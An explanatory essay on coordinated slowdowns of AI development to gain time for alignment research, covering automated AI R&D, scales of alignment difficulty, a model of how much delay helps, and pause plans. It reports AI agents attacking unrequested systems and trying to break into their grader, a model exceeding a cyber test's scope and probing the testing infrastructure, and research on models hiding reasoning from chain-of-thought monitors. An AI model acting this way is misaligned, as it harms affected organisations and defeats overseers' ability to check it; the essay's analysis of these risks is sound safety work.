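# Coordinated slowdowns of AI development to gain time for alignment research

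## Why time became the scarce resource in AI safety

In a coordinated slowdown of AI development, the companies and governments behind the most advanced AI systems agree to improve them more slowly than competition would push them to. Advocates mainly want time for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They tend to hold the moderate difficulty view, which is that this research can succeed but probably needs more years than an unrestrained race would leave. Their proposals range from an extra year or two to a delay until 2040.

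People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023, but the argument that alignment research needed more time was weaker then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could say what to do with it. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought that current models offered researchers plenty of evidence about how alignment fails, but that AI was advancing too fast for them to make proper use of it.

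### Alignment, control and the sources of progress

Developers build today's leading models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the many internal numbers of a neural network until it predicts a very large body of text well. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model will act. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process that is harder to interpret.

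An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check it. Much of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because people cannot correct mistakes in work they are unable to judge. A misaligned system pursues something else. Amodei gives a recent example, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their performance.

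Scheming is misalignment that an AI system hides. A scheming model might behave well throughout its tests so that its developers will trust it with more freedom later, and the developers would then learn very little from good test results. Plenty of misalignment involves no scheming. For example, a model may have learned to chase a high score and do so openly.

Control is a second line of defence, made up of safeguards meant to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, such as monitors that block dangerous actions and limits on what the system can reach. Control can make a flawed model usable for a time, but it may not work on a model much cleverer than its overseers. This worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task.

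Most of the growth in what AI can do comes from two inputs. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets them reach the same capability with less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. The distinction between the inputs matters for any slowdown because governments can count chips far more easily than they can measure improvements in methods.

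### AI systems that do AI research

Until recently, people made all the algorithmic progress. Now AI systems do a growing share of the work, which creates a feedback loop. A model writes code and runs experiments, the experiments lead to better training methods, and developers use those methods to train a stronger model, which can do more of the work in the next round. Researchers call the limit of this process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own experience, says the industry is well into the loop but has not reached recursive self-improvement.

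Execution is the part of AI research that has been automated furthest. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are better evidence of the trend than of any gain in real training runs.

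Models' judgement about what to try next has lagged. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. This sample favours the models because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

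People still carry out some steps of AI development, and they are slow. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up come to set its overall pace. The company has already seen this happen, as human review of code became a bottleneck once models wrote so much of it. Compute for experiments is another limit that faster coding does not remove. The pace of AI development therefore depends on how soon AI systems take over the remaining human steps and how much research a fixed stock of chips can support.

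### The pace of progress in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated its research and development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On the index's scale, to "lead" means roughly that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while humans only supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models both investigated how each kind of task was done and graded the degree of automation. They found no kind of work that Claude did with full autonomy. A company's own model is an imperfect judge of that company's automation, but grading error alone would not easily explain such a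 large rise in six months.

The index shows who does the work but not how much faster it goes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the speed of the work at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

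A doubling may sound modest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why it implies a far larger change in the work of researchers. Her argument treats overall capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so that their growth rates add up:

growth in capability = growth in compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

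Suppose the two terms used to be equal. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. But researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as hours to think of them, and in the simple economic model she uses, the two count equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

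With experimental compute fixed, doubling or tripling the rate of progress takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed. This means each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, rather than a tenfold increase in staff, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

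Others put the ratio lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would double overall progress. The less labour a doubling takes, the more each further improvement in AI tools would accelerate progress. Cotra writes that if the speed-up continues to produce further speed-ups, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She presents this as an implication of a simple model, which leaves out any bottleneck that has yet to appear. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year.

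A separate sign came from OpenAI in November, when Pachocki published a record of the company's pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

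This does not mean that AI became seven times faster at improving itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining at OpenAI barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later stages of training greatly improved the models. The slow early line therefore understates how fast AI was advancing in those years, and the ratio exaggerates the change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more mundane explanation for the kink: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and should flatten.

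The evidence from Anthropic bears more directly on the feedback loop, since METR tried to separate AI's contribution from that of compute. It supports a real acceleration in 2026, caused in large part by AI assistance, but the size of that acceleration is very uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

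### Why safety work may not keep up

Alignment researchers use the same AI tools as everyone else, which partly helps their work keep pace. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems as researchers on ten known alignment failures, compared them with 28 people experienced in AI safety, and found that the systems could reduce such failures. However, each failure had a benchmark or automated audit to measure it, and the paper cautions that the result may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

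Much of alignment research is hard to check. An engineer can time training code to see whether it got faster, but researchers can't directly measure whether a future model will stay honest once it is smarter than its examiners, so they must rely on proxies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that handing this work to AI agents could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents are not scheming. Training pushes AI systems towards output that humans approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. The volume of results makes this worse, because mistakes may run through many of them in ways that are hard to spot.

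Human attention is already scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review the roughly 50 with the highest priority.

If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little about aligning capable agents from the models of 2023, some of the necessary experiments have to wait until such agents exist. The feedback loop shortens the time between then and the arrival of systems too powerful to experiment on safely. Years of capability progress could then happen in months, and the people responsible for safety would have those months to run their tests, interpret the results and change how they train the next model.

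### The case for slowing down together

If developers would otherwise build dangerously capable systems before alignment is solved, slowing down could give researchers the time they need. Coordination matters because a developer that slows down alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes this competitive pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

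Whether time is the scarce resource depends first on how much work alignment needs. Suppose a race to build advanced AI would leave two years for that work. If the work takes five years, a slowdown would have to add three. If it takes one, no extra time is needed, and if nobody can do it in fifty, a few more years will not help much. It is also hard to predict how much time a race would leave. The AI Futures Project, which proposes a long delay in *AI 2040*, expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

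How much time companies and governments can gain depends on whether they can agree to slow down, detect cheating, and keep to the agreement while algorithms keep improving and the reward for breaking it grows.

Finally, the value of extra time depends on how well researchers use it. Three more years might be enough for the five-year problem if they study the right models and check the results carefully, but most of the work could remain undone if they study systems too weak to be informative.

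## What it means for alignment to be moderately hard

"Moderately hard" describes how much work alignment still needs relative to the time left to do it. On this view, today's methods will not be enough, but the extra time needed is short enough for a slowdown to provide. Companies and governments might be able to add three years, but they are very unlikely to be able to add sixty.

The view therefore depends as much on when dangerous systems arrive as on how hard the problem is. If AI-assisted research brings those systems closer, researchers may run out of time even though the problem is no harder. Someone could adopt the moderate view because of the acceleration of 2026, without learning anything discouraging about alignment itself.

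Some people think that present methods already come close to solving alignment, in which case a slowdown would mostly postpone the benefits of AI. Others think that alignment needs decades of work or a new science. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding or methods. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, one commenter wrote that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Another favoured heavy restrictions on compute, which they thought could often buy 15 to 30 years. People this pessimistic may welcome a slowdown of a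 few years, but their argument supports a much longer halt.

### Early attempts to grade the difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the judging according to written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large and focused scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

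Anthropic also drew finer distinctions. In "medium-easy" cases, researchers could make a lot of progress by improving techniques such as Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" cases, the best hope seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal numbers. In a "near-pessimistic" case, Anthropic suggested that it might work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime. It did not assume that any one of these cases was correct, and it warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until someone builds very powerful AI.

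Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, later illustrated the same range by comparing alignment to technical feats, from building a steam engine to settling whether P equals NP, a central question of computer science. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin turned this range into a scale by identifying, at each level, which technique would be enough to align "transformative" AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world.

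| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system plainly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback extended by AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI research assistants help to improve |
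| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability to detect deceptive thinking |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn why misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance, because experiments would be useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that does not rely on deep learning, the training of large neural networks |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

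The scale has two important breaks. Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. Martin assumes that a system which understands its situation and earns perfect ratings has probably learned to predict its human judges rather than to share their goals. Above level 7, he assumes that AI systems suddenly become much better at strategy and quickly escape every earlier alignment method, so researchers get no chance to learn from their mistakes.

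The moderate view fits levels 4 to 7 best. For intermediate cases, Martin recommended policies that give the leading projects time to develop and use better oversight. Extra years could still help at level 8, but only if theorists can make progress without dangerous systems to study.

Martin also recognized that the difficulty of alignment changes as models advance. In 2023 he placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, required roughly that level, but that its successor might already require level 5. Developers who have aligned one generation of models therefore cannot assume that they know how to align the next.

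### Who holds the view now

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, thinks that alignment is probably solvable but finds it absurd to expect a solution within three months. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he guessed that the work would take more than a year and added, "I'm not even sure a decade would be enough."

Kokotajlo's main reason is that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. Engineers usually improve a product by watching it fail and fixing the fault. A scheming system would hide the fault, so this method would not work for the failures that matter most. Kokotajlo also expects delays to add up. Developers may fundamentally change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, with many training runs each time, and may have to stop and start again more than once. Finally, an aligned model may need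 more money, more compute or a longer training run, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without them.

Kokotajlo's optimism depends heavily on help from AI. He doubts that human researchers working alone would solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a huge population of fast, trustworthy, human-level AI researchers could do so in a few years. Without that help, his view would be close to MIRI's. Although he thinks the problem is solvable, overall he expects that people will not solve it in time. Even if governments adopted his plan, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

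The plan is designed for a moderately hard alignment problem. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a way to avoid an existential catastrophe and still reach a flourishing future. The plan allows governments to extend its pause for as long as alignment remains unsolved, so ten years is not a firm estimate of the work required. One author also told a commenter that an earlier and stricter halt was a serious proposal and "might even be better".

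In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks that good choices can make the risks very small. He opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants developers to slow down enough to make those choices well.

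In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that care will also be enough for superintelligence. He considers even the industry's best practice still woefully inadequate.

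Amodei and Kokotajlo both want more time, but they would use it differently. If developers already know most of what they have to do, they need time to test longer, check more and postpone a release when the results look bad. A modest slowdown might be enough for that. If they are missing a discovery, applying the present methods more carefully won't produce it, and nobody can plan when it will happen. Much of the disagreement about how long a slowdown should last is about which of these descriptions is closer to the truth.

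Opinions about current models do not settle how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about alignment in the future. He would put the problem at the steam-engine end of Olah's range if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, but he worries about the problems that such training would not solve.

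### Why delay is worth most in the middle

A small model makes the value of time easier to see. Let D be the number of years of work that alignment needs and T the number of years available before someone builds superintelligence. The work succeeds if D is no greater than T. Nobody knows D, so the model treats it as uncertain and gives it a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of D follows the familiar bell curve. This suits a quantity that cannot be negative and that people might easily misjudge by a factor of three in either direction. With a median of m years and a spread of s,

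P(D ≤ T) = Φ(ln(T / m) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A spread of 1 means that D has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 2.7 of the median. For a median of five years, that range runs from just under two years to almost fourteen.

Suppose a race would leave one year for alignment research. The table gives the chance of success with one, two and ten years. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured D or its spread.

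| Median work needed | 1 year available | 2 years available | 10 years available | Gain from 1 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | 98% | nearly 100% | 8 points |
| 5 years | 5% | 18% | 76% | 70 points |
| 50 years | about 0% | about 0% | 5% | 5 points |

Nine more years add little if alignment probably needs only three months, because researchers will most likely succeed anyway, or if it probably needs fifty years, because they will most likely still fail. The same delay helps roughly ten times as much in the middle row, where alignment is moderately hard, as in either of the others.

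In this model, extending the available time from T₁ to T₂ helps most when the median time needed to solve alignment is √(T₁ × T₂). Going from one year to ten helps most when the median is about 3.2 years, where it adds 75 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from one year to two helps most when the median is about 1.4 years, where it adds only 27 points. A short slowdown therefore helps mainly if researchers would otherwise only just miss the deadline, while a long one helps across a wider range of difficulties.

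Someone can want the delay without being confident that alignment is moderately hard. A person who gives each row of the table a one-in-three chance would expect nine extra years to raise the probability of success by about 28 points, and more than four-fifths of that gain would come from the middle row. Greater uncertainty within each row spreads the gain more evenly across the rows. With a spread of 2, the gains become about 21, 43 and 19 points, because the extra time may then also help if a problem that looks easy proves hard or one that looks hopeless proves manageable.

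### Whether years are the right measure

Martin's scale ranks difficulty by the kind of technique that would work. It is ordinal, so level 8 is harder than level 4 but not necessarily twice as hard. He suspected large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, but said he did not know how technically difficult each step would be. For example, interpretability might be easier than scalable oversight, even though it is higher on the scale. Estimating how many years of research a level implies also requires knowing how many people are working on the problem, how much compute they have and which models they can study.

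The log-normal curve does not fit level 10, where alignment is impossible, because it implies that enough work will solve any problem. If there is a 20% chance that no amount of work would be enough, every probability in the table falls by a fifth, and the 76% in the middle row becomes about 60%. The chance of success then cannot exceed 80%, however much time is available.

The difficulty also depends on what counts as solving alignment. Martin distinguishes a method that would work on systems of any intelligence from one that is just good enough for a system that can safely take over alignment research. The second goal could take far fewer years to reach, so two people who seem to disagree about the difficulty may have different goals in mind.

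Extra years help most if the research has to be done in sequence. If it splits into independent parts, companies could finish sooner without a slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips. Kokotajlo's stops and restarts have to happen in sequence, because researchers can't repair a training method before they have seen what goes wrong with it. If such steps take up two years of a five-year programme, no budget can shorten it to less than two years. Money and time can therefore replace each other only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point is.

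Some years of research are also more useful than others. If many of the most serious safety problems arise only in systems close to human level, as Anthropic suggested in 2023, T should include only the years in which researchers have such systems to study.

A slowdown might also change D. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish how they train their models, partly because he expects safety research to go better when outsiders can see what the companies are doing. Researchers would then get more useful work done in the same calendar year, so coordination would help by more than the extra time shown in the table.

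The model's most optimistic assumption is that people will know when the work is done. Success requires developers to keep going until they reach D, but hidden failures could lead them to think they have reached it before they have. A developer who mistakes a level 6 problem for a level 3 one will stop after level 3, and extra time won't help, however many years remain.

### What models did in 2026

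In several tests in 2026, models broke rules to complete a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because this was a hacking test without safeguards, the rate is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use, but the result does show that training had not reliably taught a leading model where its task ended.

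UK AISI also ran a monitor that looked for cheating in its tests, and checked the monitor against examples people had identified by hand. Because it can miss cases, the institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one cybersecurity test, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

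These two cases give Amodei's position some support, because human choices and mistakes contributed to both. Internet access was then standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests, a practice it has since changed. The impossible task was an accident. Someone who believes that present methods are nearly sufficient can go further and treat such behaviour as an ordinary engineering problem that developers can solve with better training and more careful tests.

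Low measured rates of cheating can mislead, because a test counts only the cheating it detects. Training against detected cheating may teach a model not to cheat or not to get caught, and either would lower the measured rate. MIRI's position does not depend on current rates, since it concerns much more capable systems. Kokotajlo considers the incidents the easy kind of failure, because people noticed them. Low rates are still better news than high ones, but they are much stronger evidence about today's products than about superintelligence.

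### How well people can still monitor models

Much therefore depends on whether people can tell what a model intends. Today's leading models usually work through hard problems in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text for signs of a harmful plan. This gives developers evidence of the model's intentions that its actions alone may not provide.

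Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) investigated how long this might last in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied two abilities that would make the written reasoning less useful. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning down, which leaves a monitor nothing to read. The second is controlling what the reasoning shows, which could let a model hide a plan. They found that the first ability improves as pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and with some changes to a model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can strengthen the second.

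The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that could hide its reasoning may never do so. They still conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. This is a problem for anyone hoping to catch misalignment by reading the chain of thought, because better pretraining is one of the main ways developers make models more capable. Given these findings, the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is also a reason to expect more reasoning that nobody can read.

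The UK institute found a similar trend in models from the wider industry. In May it warned that the conditions oversight depends on were likely to weaken, and it then tracked them while testing new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. They consider oversight increasingly critical because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

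Optimists can reply that a well-trained model will have no reason to hide its plans, and that developers may find other ways to look inside it. People who think alignment is extremely hard can take the trend to confirm that oversight works only while models are too weak to defeat it.

The trend best fits the moderate view but does not prove it. Researchers can still learn a lot from reading what models write, so the problem seems possible to study. But they may learn less from each new generation, and would then have to develop replacements such as interpretability while the models keep improving. This means D may be growing while T is shrinking.

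## Slowdown, pause and halt, and the time each is meant to buy

Companies and governments could gain time for alignment research in three ways. In a slowdown, capabilities keep growing, but more slowly than they otherwise would. In a pause, developers hold capabilities at one level for a time and intend to resume afterwards. In a halt, they stop early and do not resume until there is wide agreement that doing so is safe.

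Some proposals combine a pause with a slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could begin with a temporary pause, enforced for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Training would later resume under limits on how much compute companies may spend on improving their models.

Whatever form the delay takes, what matters is how far it moves a date:

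time bought = date developers reach a dangerous level with coordination − date they would reach it without

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a deal delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. People living through such a deal would observe only the later date, because the earlier one is a forecast of when superintelligence would have arrived without the deal. If it would not have arrived until 2035, the same deal would have delayed it by only five years.

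The time gained also depends on which level of AI capability counts as dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a rule that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model for AI research. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

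A slowdown buys time in proportion to the progress that remains before models reach the dangerous level. If that progress would ordinarily take two years, slowing it to a fifth of the usual speed would make it take ten, a gain of eight years. If it would ordinarily take six months, the same slowdown would gain only two years. A slowdown therefore buys less time the longer governments delay it, whereas a one-year pause can buy a year whenever it begins, as long as models have not yet reached the dangerous level.

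### Why a one-year pause can buy less than a year

A one-year pause delays dangerous AI by a full year only if it stops everything that brings such AI closer. During a pause on training stronger models, companies may keep building data centres, and their researchers may keep finding better methods.

Suppose the dangerous level requires 100 times today's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In a normal year, training compute grows 2.5-fold and methods become four times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows tenfold a year, and developers would reach the dangerous level in two years. Now suppose they stop training stronger models for the first year.

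| What continues during the pause | Gain still needed afterwards | Dangerous level reached after | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100-fold | 3 years | 12 months |
| Growth in compute | 40-fold | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| Better methods | 25-fold | 2.4 years | 5 months |
| Both | 10-fold | 2 years | none |

In the last row, developers come out of the pause with the same chips and methods they would have had without it, so they can skip the models they did not train and still reach the dangerous level on the original date. A real pause might delay that date somewhat, because a large training run takes time and researchers learn from each model they train. It might also bring the date forward, because a bigger stock of chips allows more experiments, which could make methods improve faster after the pause.

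Anthropic recently decided to delay a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this moves dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days because the company's research continued, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

The 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* warned that if a ban on large training runs left companies free to improve algorithms and add hardware, progress after the ban ended could be much faster than it would have been without the ban. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to *AI 2040*, in which a deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033. In the example above, a hundredfold increase in compute would close the whole gap by itself. The extra chips could help with safety research while the deal holds, but if the deal collapses, the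 dangerous level may be very close.

### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that developers use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but the leading companies did not pause.

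That September, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that pauses should depend on test results. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop biological weapons. Whenever a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other developers would stop work on similar models. They would resume only after analysing the problem, adding safeguards and meeting safety thresholds.

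Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organise a coordinated pause: public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. They warned that competitors who agreed to stop work together might break antitrust law. They also left open how bad a test result would have to be to trigger a pause. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts thought that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but agreeing on a specific threshold is much harder.

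A pause triggered by a dangerous model lasts as long as the safety work takes, which makes more sense than deciding in advance that it will last six months. Its weakness is that it begins only after someone has built such a model.

### Four plans, from ten years to almost none

How much time people can gain depends largely on who is willing to act. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorted strategies by the political will they require.

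| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while capabilities grow slowly |
| B | A determined US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly shaky handoff |
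| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Getting safety research out of the models and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |

A handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems run further AI development and safety work. Greenblatt also described a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort and the main task is to build political will. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Given how likely he thought each plan was, he still believed people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

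Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Ten years would leave time for many rounds of training a somewhat stronger model, studying how it fails and changing the methods.

Plan B leaves room for a few such rounds at most, and even one to three years may be more than the United States can gain by pausing alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In Lifland's version of Plan B, the US government therefore tries to slow China down as well, while American companies develop AI as slowly as they can without losing.

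Plan C assumes that a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of research notes that accompany *AI 2040*, describes how the company might use that time. It keeps improving its models until they could take over AI research and safety work if they were aligned. It then stops and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, with the models doing much of the work. The company saves part of the lead for after the handoff, because the AI systems will need time to build their successors safely. Even with that lead, the summary describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome.

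In Plan D the company does not slow down significantly. The safety team has a small share of the compute and may be unable to stop its employer from training stronger models, so it has to make better use of the time it has while the race continues.

Under Plan C, the company can stop only for its lead time, which is how long a rival would take to catch up. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in his own name, calls spending this time on safety "burning a lead". If every company races to have a lead to burn later, none of them may end up with much of one. An international agreement can gain more time because the main rivals stop too, but only for as long as they keep to it.

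In the previous section's model, if the work needs a median of five years and a race leaves only one, the chance of success is 5%. Adding six months, as in Plan C, raises it to 11%. Adding two years, as in Plan B, raises it to 30%, and adding ten, as in Plan A, raises it to 78%. The model may undervalue Plan C, because a month of work alongside AI researchers that are nearly ready for a handoff might achieve much more than a month of work today.

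### Plan S, the early halt

*AI 2040* adds Plan S, in which countries stop AI development early and keep it stopped for several years or more. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a detailed agreement of this kind. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, so the ban would rule out new models trained with as much computation as some already released by 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems.

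The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Otherwise, developers could build increasingly capable models without exceeding the compute limit, and the halt would have the same problem as the one-year pause in the example.

Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as ban further training. A model that could automate much of AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it might find methods that make up for a shortage of chips.

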